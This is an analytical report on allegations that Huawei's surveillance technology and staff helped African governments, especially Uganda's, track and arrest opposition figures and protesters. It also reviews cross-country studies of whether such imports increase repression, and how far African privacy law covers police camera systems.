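The claim that Huawei helps African governments spy on their opponents comes mainly from a 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation, which describes two alleged cases.

The first is about Robert Kyagulanyi, the Ugandan pop star and opposition politician known as Bobi Wine. When he returned from Washington with American backing in 2018, a police surveillance unit in Kampala had orders to read his encrypted messages. Its six officers spent days trying and failing to get into his WhatsApp and Skype with spyware, software that secretly copies what is on a phone. Then they asked the Huawei staff who worked in their offices for help. "The Huawei technicians worked for two days and helped us puncture through," one senior officer told the Journal. The engineers got into a WhatsApp group named Firebase crew, after Kyagulanyi's band. The authorities blocked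 the street rallies he was planning and arrested him and dozens of supporters.

Security officials in Zambia said two Huawei experts who worked in a surveillance unit at the telecoms regulator, Zicta, helped the government find a team of bloggers who ran a site critical of President Edgar Lungu. The officials said the experts gained access to the bloggers' phones and Facebook pages, pinpointed their locations, and stayed in touch with the police who went to arrest them in Solwezi, in the north-west.

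Everyone accused has denied the allegations. Huawei told the Journal that it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" to do such things, and that an internal investigation had cleared its staff. IT-Online's *Huawei takes on The Wall Street Journal* (2019) reported that Huawei then sent a legal letter accusing the Journal of publishing statements the paper had reason to know were false. SecurityWeek's *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents* reported that a spokesman for Uganda's president called the story "totally false", Zambia's government spokeswoman called it malicious, and the Chinese embassy in Kampala dismissed it as fake news.

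The Zambian denial is the least convincing, because Lungu's party had already boasted about the arrests. In April it posted on Facebook that police officers working with "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked the bloggers down. Its spokesman, Antonio Mwanza, then told the Journal that the government asks Zicta to help find people who spread fake news, and that Zicta works with Huawei. Mwanza may have exaggerated Huawei's part to impress or frighten people, but a ruling party has no obvious reason to invent a foreign company's role in its own police work.

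The Ugandan story relies more on unnamed officers, though the Journal also reviewed internal police documents that named the engineers. The government confirmed that Huawei technicians worked with its police and intelligence agencies but refused to discuss the interception. Ugandan officials said Huawei's representatives stopped attending technical briefings after the Journal sent the company questions.

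The Ugandan officers used spyware and the Zambian unit used phone location data and access to accounts, so neither story involves a street camera. Huawei told the Journal that it had never sold a safe-city system in Zambia, which fits the loan record, since Lusaka's cameras came from ZTE. The investigation doesn't show that safe-city cameras serve repression, although some people cite it as proof.

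The source of the request in Kampala bears on who sets the norms. According to the Journal, it came from the Ugandan police, who already had the spyware and the orders, and Huawei's staff supplied the skill. The paper found no evidence that Beijing was spying in Africa, that executives in China knew of or approved the work, or that Huawei's network made it especially easy. Before the 2016 election, Uganda's government had also obtained surveillance technology from the British-based Gamma Group and reportedly used it against opponents, according to the AI Incident Database's *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), reproducing a Quartz article.

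Feldstein, the political scientist who later testified to the US commission, said when the Journal briefed him that its findings suggested Chinese companies were pushing a surveillance agenda and not just working for the money. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the Journal found no instruction from Huawei's headquarters. Two engineers who sit in a customer's office every day might help with almost anything the customer asks. Chinese officials did help sell the systems, though. An official from the embassy in Kampala accompanied Ugandans to the headquarters, where they received details of Huawei's surveillance systems around the world.

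### Kampala's cameras

The strongest evidence of police using cameras against protesters also comes from Uganda, much of it from the police themselves. In August 2019, when the installation in Kampala was about 85% complete, the force announced that it was already using facial recognition and AI in its work, BusinessDay reported. Opposition politicians expected the cameras to be used against them. Ingrid Turinawe of the Forum for Democratic Change called the project "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us" (BusinessLIVE, *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical*, 2019).

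On 18 and 19 November 2020, protests broke out after the police arrested two presidential candidates, including Kyagulanyi. More than 50 people died. Police officials then confirmed that Huawei's cameras had helped them find some of the at least 836 people they had arrested, according to the Quartz article. President Yoweri Museveni praised the system on Twitter and said it had 83 monitoring centres with 522 operators.

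UG Daily Eye's *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020), a blog copy of a Ugandan newspaper story, reports that the police arrested more than 1,000 people after tracking them with Huawei's facial recognition. The police had confirmed only that the cameras helped with some of the arrests. Cameras can help without face-matching software, for example when an officer recognises a neighbour in a recording or reads a number plate off the screen. The story also quotes an unnamed official who said that Huawei's work ended with the installation, while Quartz's source said that Huawei staff were still in the country installing the system.

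The police would presumably call this ordinary detective work, since some of the protesters fought with security forces and police in many countries would look through footage after a riot. The official death toll was 54, but the lawyer Nick Opiyo, who was collecting evidence of unlawful killings by security forces, believes the true number was almost three times that. The cameras may well have filmed some of those deaths. Neither Quartz nor Bloomberg, which later investigated the system, describes the police using the footage to identify the killers.

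Bloomberg's *Uganda’s sweeping surveillance state is built on national ID cards* (2024), written with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes how Ugandan police search for people using a $126 million Huawei camera system. At a science fair in Kampala, officers showed students how the system captures faces and number plates. Two officers told the reporters that when the person they are looking for isn't in the police mugshot database, they get a photograph from NIRA, the agency that runs the national identity register, and enter it into the camera system, which notifies them of a match. The reporters also found that the cameras are concentrated along roads near the homes of leading opposition figures.

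The head of NIRA, Rosemary Kisembo, denied that the police could get into the register so easily. She said they always needed a court order and that the system records every search. A third officer told Bloomberg that he could open the data from his own computer and had run searches for friends without a court order. The Auditor General's findings fit the officer's account better. In 2022 his office reported that 67 companies and state bodies had "irregular" access to the register, and that 41 of them had signed no agreement about how they could use it.

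Ugandan police have admitted using the cameras after a protest, officers have described how they put people on the watch-list, and an auditor has found that access to the photographs is loosely controlled. Huawei built the alert function, but the practice is mostly Ugandan. Ugandan officers choose whom to look for, and they take the photographs from a register that a German company, Mühlbauer, first helped to build.

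It is unclear how much the cameras contributed to the crackdown around the January 2026 election, in which Museveni won a seventh term. Soldiers besieged Kyagulanyi's home. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda post election assault on political opposition* (2026) reports that he said he escaped after they raided the compound and switched off its electricity and CCTV. The army chief, Muhoozi Kainerugaba, said the authorities had detained 2,000 opposition supporters and killed 30, according to Reuters' *Uganda detains 2 000 opposition supporters, kills 30 after disputed election* (2026). Global Issues' *Fear grows as freedoms shrink in Uganda* (2026) reports that by July the UN's human rights office was describing a growing climate of fear and more reports of enforced disappearances.

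The police had more equipment than in 2020. *World Report 2026; Uganda* (2026), from Human Rights Watch, records that the government kept installing video surveillance in public places. In January 2025 it also introduced digital number plates meant to show a vehicle's location in real time. But according to Scoop's *Uganda*, the surveillance that UN experts reported before the vote again targeted phones, through hacking and spyware. In *How personal data was politicized in Uganda’s 2026 elections* (2026), the campaign group Unwanted Witness announced a report on how politicians and agencies had used citizens' data in the campaign. That report could show whether the cameras mattered.

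### Cases with less evidence

Outside Uganda, most claims of political use come from the IDS study and interviews with its editors, and some are much stronger than others.

| Country | The claim | Tool | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Surveillance of activists during the protests of 2024 and 2025, and later abductions of several of them | Not named | Any link between a camera and an abduction |
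| Zimbabwe | Police identify critics and protesters by facial recognition | Facial recognition | A case with a name, a date and a match |
| Mozambique | Cameras stand where the opposition is strong | Street cameras | A comparison with areas that have similar crime |
| Algeria | "Smart city" projects became the security forces' main tools | Cameras and linked systems | Arrests that somebody can trace to footage |
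| Republic of the Congo | Arrests of opposition figures, journalists and activists as cameras spread | Not named | Any link between the two |

The Kenyan claim is the most serious because it concerns abductions, but CMS's summary doesn't identify a tool. Nairobi's cameras would have been useful for following a crowd, but less so for finding where an organiser sleeps, which phone records can show. Someone abducting activists might have used either or both.

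Sources differ on whether facial recognition is used against dissent in Zimbabwe. Wakabi told CIVICUS that it "is being used to suppress dissent" there, as in Uganda. IPS and CMS, summarising the same study, write only that government critics fear this. Police statements support Wakabi's claim about Uganda. Global Voices reports that Huawei and Hikvision have led the rollout of facial recognition cameras in Zimbabwe's main cities, which shows that police could use them this way, but not that they have.

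Activists have raised the same fear about a project with no Chinese builder named. Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt faces criticism over biometric surveillance project for new smart city* describes Zim Cyber City, a $500 million gated development outside Harare that involves a Dubai business group and will need a facial recognition system. President Emmerson Mnangagwa's government says it will curb crime. Regardless of who makes the cameras, the activists were worried about their use by a state known for police violence and unlawful arrests.

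The case that Mozambique's cameras serve a political purpose rests on their location. IPS reports the finding that they stand where political opposition is concentrated, and Wakabi told CIVICUS that the authorities had "reportedly" placed them there. But opposition parties often do best in cities, where police also put cameras because of crime and traffic, so the overlap could arise without any political intent. A more convincing study would compare neighbourhoods with similar crime and different votes. Uganda's cameras near individual politicians' houses are harder to explain by crime, though well-known politicians may also live near main roads.

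The Journal reported that Ugandan security officials visited Algiers in 2017 to study a video surveillance system with centres for mass monitoring and cyber-surveillance. One official told the paper that they had discussed "hacking individuals in the opposition who can threaten national security". The paper also reported that Huawei operated the system, which the company denied, and Algeria's foreign ministry didn't respond, according to SecurityWeek. If the official's account is right, one African security service was passing its practice to another, which doesn't fully fit the idea that norms travel from Beijing.

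There is less evidence of the systems being used against protesters in Algeria. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the Algerian part of the IDS study, observes that systems introduced as smart-city projects often became the main tools of the security forces. She doesn't claim that footage led to particular arrests, and CMS reports that her concern is about future demonstrations.

In the Republic of the Congo, cameras spread through Brazzaville and Pointe-Noire while police were arresting opposition politicians, journalists and human rights activists. ADF Magazine attributes this observation to the IDS researchers, although the country isn't one of the 11 they studied. The timing alone doesn't show that police used the cameras to make the arrests, since governments without smart cameras also arrest journalists.

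### Staying away

A chilling effect occurs when people give up something lawful, such as going to a march or meeting a source, because they fear being identified and punished later. This can happen without any arrests. It may be the largest political effect of the cameras, and it is the hardest to observe because it consists of things people didn't do.

The evidence that surveillance causes fear and self-censorship in Africa is mostly testimony. Wakabi says that activists and journalists are less willing to attend protests because they fear being arrested later, and that civil society groups worry more about their members. Opiyo told Bloomberg that there is "pervasive fear and self-censorship" in his work. Agather Atuhaire, a Ugandan journalist who revealed what parliament had spent on two luxury cars, now checks her rearview mirror to see if she is being followed and asks friends to escort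 her home.

These witnesses speak from experience, but their fear has several causes. Opiyo has been through an armed arrest with a sack over his head. Atuhaire learned from a leaked police report that investigators had followed her movements, phone records and social media accounts. Neither witness singles out street cameras. A person in Kampala might avoid protests for fear of being recognised or of being shot, and an interviewer will have trouble separating the two.

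A survey experiment could estimate how much facial-recognition cameras deter people from protesting. Researchers would ask 2,000 randomly chosen residents whether they would join a peaceful march, and tell a random half of them that cameras with facial recognition cover the route. If 24% of that half said yes, compared with 30% of the others, the cameras would be the likely reason for the six-point gap, because the groups were chosen at random and the margin of error is about four points. Researchers could tell a third group about soldiers on the route, to compare fear of soldiers with fear of cameras. In countries like Uganda, some people won't tell a stranger that they would march against the government, so the survey would understate how many people want to protest and might also misjudge the effect of the cameras.

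Comparing crowd sizes in squares with and without cameras would measure behaviour rather than intentions. But protests come in waves, and governments tend to put cameras where people already gather, so the comparison would have the same problem as the crime figures.

A protester who believes that a broken camera can recognise her may still stay at home, so the faults that make these systems poor at catching thieves don't make them harmless. Vendors in their brochures, and sometimes campaigners in their warnings, add to this fear by exaggerating what the cameras can do. When Uganda's police announced that the cameras had helped them find protesters, the announcement also served as a warning to anyone who might join the next protest.

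Still, people protest in cities with many cameras. Nairobi had nearly 2,000, and Kenyans demonstrated there in 2024 and 2025, though nobody knows how many more would have come without the cameras.

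## Whether importing surveillance makes governments more repressive

Ugandan police used Huawei cameras to find protesters in 2020, but they had been arresting opposition politicians long before the cameras went up. How much the equipment added is hard to judge from Uganda alone, because no one can observe what the police would have done without it. Two research teams have tried to get around this problem for Chinese technology by comparing many countries over many years.

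### Effect or selection

A government that fears its critics has a reason to buy surveillance equipment. If buyers are more repressive than other governments, the equipment may have made them so, or they may have bought it because they already were. Social scientists call the second possibility selection, and it can produce a large gap in repression between buyers and non-buyers even when the equipment has no effect on repression.

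Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten governments plan to crack down on critics and ten similar ones don't. Each government in the first group arrests 30 critics a year and each in the second arrests 10, with or without surveillance equipment. Most of those planning a crackdown buy a system, and a few of the others do too:

| | Planning a crackdown | Not planning one | Average arrests per government |
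|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a system | 8 | 2 | 26 |
| Did not buy | 2 | 8 | 14 |

Buyers arrest almost twice as many critics as non-buyers, though the equipment has no effect at all in this example.

Comparing each government with its own past removes the effect of its permanent traits, so a government that has always been repressive no longer distorts the result. The comparison still fails if a government becomes more repressive for other reasons in the same year that it buys surveillance systems, because purchases and arrests then rise together. Selection can also hide a real effect. If the governments that buy the most equipment already block most critical websites, they have little room to get worse, and the data will show little change.

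### Huawei projects in 32 African countries

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2022) uses AidData's records to study 84 Huawei projects, worth nearly $400 million, in 32 African countries between 2000 and 2017. Autocracies received 81% of the money, and Cameroon and Chad each got more than all of Africa's democracies combined.

To measure repression, they used ratings from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to score countries on many aspects of politics. Four of its questions cover how often the government blocks websites with political content, how often it shuts the internet down, how thoroughly it monitors social media, and how likely the police are to arrest someone for a political post online. Higher scores here mean more repression. On web filtering, the average African autocracy scores 0.60, about the same as Angola, and the average democracy scores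 −0.87, about the same as Senegal. That gap of 1.47 points is a useful yardstick for the results.

Carter and Carter estimated the effect in three ways. In the simplest, they tested whether a country's ratings rose in the year after it received more Huawei money than usual. They compared each country with itself over time and subtracted whatever changed across Africa in the same year. They also adjusted for protests, civil conflict, coup attempts, elections, income, oil production, and internet and mobile phone use.

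The next method, difference-in-differences, treats a project as a lasting change. A country counts as a recipient from the year it gets a project above a certain size, and the researchers compare the change in its ratings with the change in countries without one. This assumes that both groups' ratings would have moved in parallel without Huawei's projects.

The last method, synthetic control, doesn't need that assumption. For each recipient, the researchers combine the records of countries without a project into a stand-in that closely tracks the recipient in the years before its project. If the recipient's ratings then rise above the stand-in's, the difference is the estimated effect. Carter and Carter required eight years of history before each project, so they couldn't apply the method to a country whose first large project came before about 2008.

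All three methods gave higher repression ratings in autocracies after Huawei projects. The table shows the estimates from the two methods that use a size threshold, for projects of at least $10 million. An asterisk marks results that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if the projects had no effect.

| Rating | Autocracies, difference-in-differences | Autocracies, synthetic control | Democracies, difference-in-differences | Democracies, synthetic control |
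|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web filtering | +0.27* | +0.57* | +0.13 | −0.07 |
| Internet shutdowns | +0.09* | +0.39* | +0.47* | −0.16 |
| Social-media monitoring | +0.12* | +0.38* | −0.20 | +0.06 |
| Arrests for online content | +0.10 | +0.25* | −0.16 | 0.00 |

Web filtering in the autocracies rose by between 19% and 39% of the gap in filtering between Senegal and Angola. The increase was larger for bigger projects. Under synthetic control, filtering rose by 0.16 for projects of at least $500,000, 0.31 for those of at least $1 million and 0.57 for those of at least $10 million. This pattern supports the study's finding, because a real effect would probably grow with project size.

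The researchers found no change in large-scale violence, such as political killings or excessive force against crowds. They had expected this, since a government that can identify individual critics has less need for indiscriminate violence. But if monitoring had replaced violence, violence should have fallen.

### How solid the African result is

Carter and Carter conclude that Huawei's projects had no clear effect in democracies. But in their table, the difference-in-differences estimate of the rise in shutdowns is five times as large for democracies as for autocracies. They mention this as a possibility but give it little weight, which is reasonable because only three African democracies received a project of $10 million or more. With so few countries, though, the data can't rule out an effect either. The synthetic-control estimate for social-media monitoring in democracies has a margin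 of error wide enough to include an increase nearly four times the one in autocracies. The result for autocracies rests on only seven countries with projects of that size.

The two methods' estimates also differ more than Carter and Carter suggest when they call them very similar. For shutdowns in autocracies, one estimate is more than four times the other. Both have the same sign, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

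The effect sizes from the simplest method are the most quotable and the least safe. Carter and Carter write that a 10% increase in Huawei transfers raises web filtering by about 5.2% of the gap between autocracies and democracies, and that a 50% increase raises it by 26%. Their regression gives a coefficient of 0.008, meaning that the filtering score rises by 0.008 when the Huawei variable rises by one unit. They never state what a unit is. The published percentages come out only if a 10% increase counts as ten units:

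10 × 0.008 = 0.08, or about 5% of 1.47

Researchers usually convert sums of money like these into logarithms, because a few huge projects would otherwise dominate the result. If Carter and Carter did so, a 10% increase moves the variable by only 0.095, the natural logarithm of 1.1:

0.095 × 0.008 = 0.0008, or about 0.05% of 1.47

That is a hundred times smaller than the published figure. If a unit is a million dollars instead, the 5% applies to a $10 million project, which is ten units, and not to a 10% increase. Either way, the percentages are not reliable enough to repeat until the unit is published. The coefficient may still describe a meaningful effect. With logarithms, going from no project to a $10 million one changes the variable by about 16 and the filtering score by 0.13, about 9% of the gap.

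Carter and Carter tested for selection by checking whether the countries that received Huawei money in a given year had been more repressive the year before. In autocracies they found no sign of this, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the selection story, in which governments that are already tightening control go to Huawei a year or so later. In democracies one of the four checks failed, although the paper reports no such problem. Huawei money went to democracies that had had fewer shutdowns the year before, and the result is far too strong to be due to chance. The later rise in shutdowns in those democracies could partly be a return to normal after a quiet spell.

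The check looks back only one year, so it can't detect a government that decides to tighten control and signs a contract in the same year. Adjusting for the number of protests helps only if the government was alarmed by a protest that the data recorded.

### Few of the projects were cameras

The study's data stop in 2017, before most of the camera loans with known dates and before Kampala's cameras were finished.

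Communications made up 60% of the value of the earlier projects. Energy came second, and included large electricity projects in Cameroon and Ethiopia. Carter and Carter count the energy projects because cameras need power, but hospitals need power too, so an electricity project does not necessarily support surveillance. Many of the education projects seem to have been donations of computers.

The data also seem to miss much of Huawei's business. Kenya and Zambia aren't among the 15 largest recipients, although Nairobi was the site of Huawei's first safe-city project in Africa and a Chinese loan started the Smart Zambia programme in 2015. If 60% of the $400 million went on communications, that is $240 million, whereas Gagliardone cites $6.8 billion in Chinese loans for African communications between 2000 and 2016. The two figures come from different databases and the larger one includes ZTE's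 projects, but differences in definition alone can't explain a gap this large. Carter and Carter cite an estimate that Huawei built as much as 70% of Africa's telecoms networks.

Many countries in the comparison group must therefore have been using Chinese equipment too, so the true effect could be larger than the estimate. But if nearly all the countries have Huawei equipment, the recipients differ mainly in having received a project that AidData recorded, and they may be the governments with the closest ties to Beijing.

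None of the four ratings concerns street cameras, so the study is indirect evidence about safe-city systems. Huawei's networks generally contain devices that inspect internet traffic and can block websites, so a telecoms project could plausibly lead to more web filtering. Cameras can't block websites, but the study suggests that autocracies use imported technology to control critics when the technology allows it, and a camera network allows some forms of control.

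### The same question for the whole world

Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, repeated the analysis worldwide, mainly using synthetic control. Their source covers 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries, worth about $1.6 billion. Because 34 countries received at least $1 million in a year, the global version depends much less on a handful of cases. It also weakens the impression that Huawei prefers dictators. Democracies received about 55% of the money, although autocracies received nearly 70% when Indonesia, the largest recipient, is excluded. After the study accounted for other features, regime type didn't predict which countries got Huawei projects, but large populations, low incomes and existing Chinese aid did.

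The main result held for projects of at least $1 million. Ratings for all four kinds of online repression rose in autocracies, and none changed clearly in democracies. In *Online Appendix*, Carter and Carter (2024) report the article's many checks and describe the results as essentially unchanged, but some of the numbers don't support that. In autocracies, the rise in social-media monitoring disappears with difference-in-differences, and web filtering doesn't clearly rise with the simplest method. Only the increase in shutdowns is clear under all three methods. That is awkward for the argument because shutdowns depend less on imported equipment than the other three kinds of repression do. A government can usually impose one by ordering phone companies to cut service.

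An expert who reads that Huawei is active in a country might assume that surveillance is increasing there and rate it accordingly. Carter and Carter reasoned that such an expert would react the same way to other Chinese activity, so they tested whether Chinese aid, weapons and official finance also went with higher ratings. They report finding no evidence of this, but their figures show some. In autocracies, above-average Chinese official finance went with more social-media monitoring (+0.31) and more arrests (+0.19), and aid went with more shutdowns (+0.18). These increases are about as large as some of those after Huawei projects. The experts may have scored countries by their closeness to China, or governments close to China may have been becoming more repressive whatever they bought. In either case, Huawei's equipment would account for less of the increase seen after its projects.

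Other checks support the result. The spread of internet access, broadband and telephones had no measurable effect on repression, so the result doesn't simply reflect countries becoming more digital. Another check replaced V-Dem's ratings with those of Freedom House, an American organisation that scores internet freedom out of 100. Autocracies lost about three points after a project of at least $1 million. The loss came from obstacles to access and violations of users' rights, while the score for limits on content, such as blocked websites, didn't worsen.

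The most useful addition concerns democracies. An average of zero can hide increases in some countries and decreases in others, and Carter and Carter looked for the institutions that make the difference. For social-media monitoring, the estimated effect of a Huawei project in a democracy depends on V-Dem's rule-of-law score, which runs from 0 to 1:

effect = 1.43 − 1.78 × rule-of-law score

At a score of 0.9 the effect is −0.18, a small fall in monitoring. At 0.6 it is +0.36, close to the increase that synthetic control gave for African autocracies. The effect is zero at about 0.8. Strong civil society and a free press had similar effects. Fefer, in *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a Stanford summary of the article, adds that weakened democracies tend to use internet shutdowns and monitoring, and seldom block websites or arrest people. Fefer gives the example of India, which often shuts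 down the internet.

### Buying after unrest

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (revised April 2025), covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which companies from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136. The economists started with the sources for a 2019 index by Feldstein, then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies in the index and of 2,878 more from a financial database. Software extracted the seller, buyer and year of each deal, and research assistants checked the results.

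Chinese companies made 250 of the deals and American companies made 215. Among smart-city deals, China led with 158, followed by Germany with 124. Beraja and colleagues describe the technology as facial recognition, but the collection of deals is somewhat broader. One of their examples is an Israeli "digital intelligence" product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug traffickers' assets.

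The team sorted buyers by Polity score, a scale on which political scientists rate regimes from −10 to 10, and put every country below 7 among the "autocracies and weak democracies". They conclude that these countries are more likely to import surveillance AI, and a reader could easily take this to mean that they buy more of it. They buy less:

| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
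|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Autocracies and weak democracies import less advanced technology, such as robots and lasers, than mature democracies of the same economic size, but they import almost as much surveillance AI. The finding about China is stronger. China's sales of surveillance AI are skewed towards autocracies and weak democracies by about 22 percentage points, compared with its sales of other advanced technology. American sales show no such skew. Chinese aid doesn't explain the pattern.

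The researchers also found that in autocracies and weak democracies, a large increase in unrest (one standard deviation) raised the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal in the same year by 7 to 10 percentage points. Unrest had no clear effect on deals in the years before or after, and mature democracies showed no such response. The 7-point estimate has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the evidence is fairly thin. The unrest measure is also crude, because it comes from software that scans news reports and counts expressions of disapproval, demands and investigations along with protests and violence.

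Buying a system within the year in response to unrest is surprisingly fast for a state. In Mauritius, two years passed between Huawei's offer and the contract. Unrest may have pushed governments to sign deals they were already negotiating, or prompted companies to announce them. Kenya's purchase after the Westgate attack shows that a shock can speed up a purchase, though Kenya was responding to terrorism, not unrest.

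Beraja and colleagues also claim that governments want Chinese AI in particular after unrest, because they found no similar response in purchases from the United States. But their estimate for American deals is also positive, and it is too imprecise to rule out a response as large as the Chinese one.

### Do the buyers then get worse?

Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the purchases caused the decline. They suggest that both may be "joint outcomes" of a government's move towards more control.

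The study's secondary results justify the caution. When only smart-city deals were counted, the closest match to safe-city systems, the decline was less than half as large and no longer distinguishable from zero. Buying American surveillance AI was associated with about the same decline as buying Chinese surveillance AI, though the American estimate was less certain. Among these countries, one of the 21 that imported Chinese AI heavily during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others. A gap at least that wide in that direction would occur by chance about one time in nine.

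Beraja and colleagues rely on deals that companies chose to announce. They worried that American firms might not disclose sales to unpopular governments, so they repeated the comparison without the United States and got nearly the same result. That check doesn't address selective disclosure by firms from other countries. An announcement is also evidence only that a deal was signed, not that the cameras worked. A deal for one airport counts the same as a deal for a capital city, and the team knew the price of only about 5% of the deals.

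The main analysis covers the 100 largest economies, which leaves 1,488 deals and 92 importing countries. The other 44 importers account for only 9% of the deals, so excluding them hardly changes a worldwide result. The exclusion matters more for Africa, because it removes economies as small as Rwanda's or Mauritius's. The pattern after unrest may also hold in such countries, but this study can't show whether it does.

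### No general shift towards authoritarianism

Gagliardone studied the same question through loans and individual countries, and came to a different conclusion in 2020. He wrote that more finance from China "has not led to an increase in authoritarianism" or to wider use of a Chinese model of the internet. Only 27 African countries had received Chinese loans for communications. Lending also varied widely by year, from nothing in 2000 to more than $2 billion in each of the peak years, 2006 and 2013. The loans went to authoritarian governments, such as Ethiopia's and the Democratic Republic of Congo's, and to more democratic ones, such as Kenya's and Ghana's.

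Gagliardone's argument depends heavily on Ethiopia, which opened up in 2018 although it had received far more of the money than any other country. That doesn't show that the Chinese-built network made no difference, because a government may open up for other reasons and still have better tools for repression if it later reverses course. War broke out in Tigray in November 2020, a month before his paper appeared, and the region had no phone or internet service for much of the next two years.

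Gagliardone didn't run a statistical comparison, so his claim is weaker evidence about cause than it sounds. It also conflicts less with Carter and Carter's claim than it appears to. He asked whether whole political systems became more authoritarian, while they asked whether governments filtered and monitored more online and arrested more people for online activity. A government could do all of that without moving on a scale of democracy. Carter and Carter also say it is unclear whether Huawei's technology helps autocrats stay in power.

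Later fieldwork supports Gagliardone's account of how Huawei operates when it enters a country. *Unpacking China's Digital Ascent in the Global South* draws on 107 interviews in Algeria and Egypt between 2021 and 2024, and concludes that the company imposed no single model and adapted to each government's plans for infrastructure and skills transfer. But interviews about business strategy can't measure repression, and adapting to an authoritarian government's plans may include helping it watch people. For Kenya, Wu's *Exporting the China Model?* contrasts the view that Chinese technology firms are instruments of their state with field research that contests it.

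### What follows for the supplier and the buyer

Carter and Carter found that repression rose with Huawei's products mainly in autocracies and, in the global data, in democracies with weak courts, a weak press or weak civil society. If the products carried Chinese norms with them, repression should rise wherever they go, so this pattern fits better with the idea that buyers set the norms. It also gives some support to the view that legislators and courts set the limits. The supplier still has a smaller role, because a government that wants to read its critics' messages needs somebody to sell it the tools and, as in Kampala, engineers who know how to use them.

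Beraja and colleagues' results point towards the buyer too, because a government that orders equipment in a year of unrest has its own reason to buy it. But they also found that China sells this technology to autocracies and weak democracies much more than other exporters do. They suggest several possible reasons, including low prices, features that Chinese police had asked for, and hidden subsidies, but can't distinguish between them with their data. The explanation based on features would most support the view that the supplier matters. Members of the same team had earlier found that Chinese police agencies bought facial recognition partly to suppress unrest, and that companies that won police contracts became more likely to export. A product developed for those agencies might suit a foreign police force with the same aims better than one designed for shops.

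### A study that could settle it

Selection bias is always possible when comparing governments that wanted the equipment with governments that didn't. A better comparison is between governments that all wanted it, where some had to wait for reasons unrelated to their politics. Huawei's African projects came in two waves, in 2009–10 and 2014–15, each worth about a third of the 18-year total. Carter and Carter trace the first to China's stimulus spending after the financial crisis and the second to the extension to Africa of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. A researcher could compare governments that signed contracts just in time for a wave with governments that signed slightly too late. Because Beijing decided when money was plentiful, a government's existing plans for a crackdown would be less likely to explain a difference in repression. However, the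 number of countries would be small, and the waves brought more than surveillance equipment, so other Chinese spending could also explain a difference.

Comparing cities within one country provides more cases and is fairer, because the cities share a government, a police force and a set of laws. The outcome measured should also be one that cameras in particular would change. Police without cameras mostly arrest protesters on the spot, but cameras let them search the footage and make arrests over the following weeks, as Uganda's police did in November 2020. Suppose that 90 of every 100 protest arrests happen on the day of the march in all the cities at first, and that the number drops to 60 in cities that get cameras but stays at 90 in cities still waiting for them. A general crackdown would raise arrests in both groups, but it wouldn't move them to later days only in the cities with cameras.

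Police can also find people later through their phones, so the cities being compared would need similar mobile coverage. Researchers would have to know when each camera network began working, since the contract may have been signed years earlier. They would not need police cooperation for everything, because a charge sheet normally gives the dates of both the alleged offence and the arrest.

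## Whether African law binds the police who run the systems

Carter and Carter found that repression rose less after Huawei projects in democracies with strong courts. But courts can hold the police only to laws that cover them, and many African privacy laws exempt police work. Where the laws do cover police work, hardly anyone has asked a judge to apply them to street cameras.

### Treaties and constitutions

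The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty, contains no right to privacy. According to *Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa* (Mutuma, 2025), the Charter's negotiators removed privacy from the early drafts for the sake of communitarian values. States could amend the Charter or add a protocol. Otherwise, the bodies that apply the Charter can read privacy into the rights it contains.

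The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the African Charter, has addressed surveillance mostly through guidelines and resolutions. In its 2015 guidelines on counter-terrorism, it called for an independent authority to approve surveillance. In Resolution 473 of 2021 it called for a study of AI and human rights, and in Resolution 573 of 2023 it asked states to limit communications surveillance to targeted cases. A campaigner could argue that the same reasoning covers street cameras, but the 2023 resolution concerns phones and messages. Commission resolutions don't bind states the way a treaty does.

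The Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cyber security and personal data, binds the states that have ratified it. They include Ghana, according to Data Protection Africa, as well as Mauritius, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia, all of which have bought camera systems. Under Article 10, a government that processes personal data for public security or to detect crime needs a law or regulation for it, and must first get advice from its data protection authority. These requirements would limit police camera networks, but Article 9 allows exceptions in other national laws, and Mutuma reports criticism that the convention's terms are ambiguous and set no clear minimum.

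Almost half of African states recognise privacy in their constitutions, by Mutuma's count, but the wording affects whether that protection covers street cameras. Ghana's Article 18(2), which DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Ghana* reproduces, protects the privacy of a person's "home, property, correspondence or communication". A street is none of these, so a government lawyer could argue that the article does not protect the privacy of a woman crossing the road in Kumasi. Kenya's Article 31 grants a general right to privacy, with examples that include the right not to have information about one's private affairs unnecessarily revealed. A Kenyan challenging the cameras would therefore have a stronger initial argument than a Ghanaian.

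### How the police are exempt

National data protection acts are more detailed, and many of them draw heavily on European law. In 2023 Daud Suleman, then head of Malawi's communications regulator, MACRA, said the country needed a law in line with international frameworks such as the GDPR (Ngwenyama, 2023, *Malawi needs data protection laws against exploitation*). Malawi's *Data Protection Act 2024* (2024) gives people rights to access, move, correct and erase their data, to restrict or object to its use, and to protection from automated decisions, all of which have counterparts in the GDPR. Some of the borrowing may have come through other African countries, since CIPIT's *Review of the Malawi Data Protection Act 2024* finds similarities with their acts and with the African Union's data policy.

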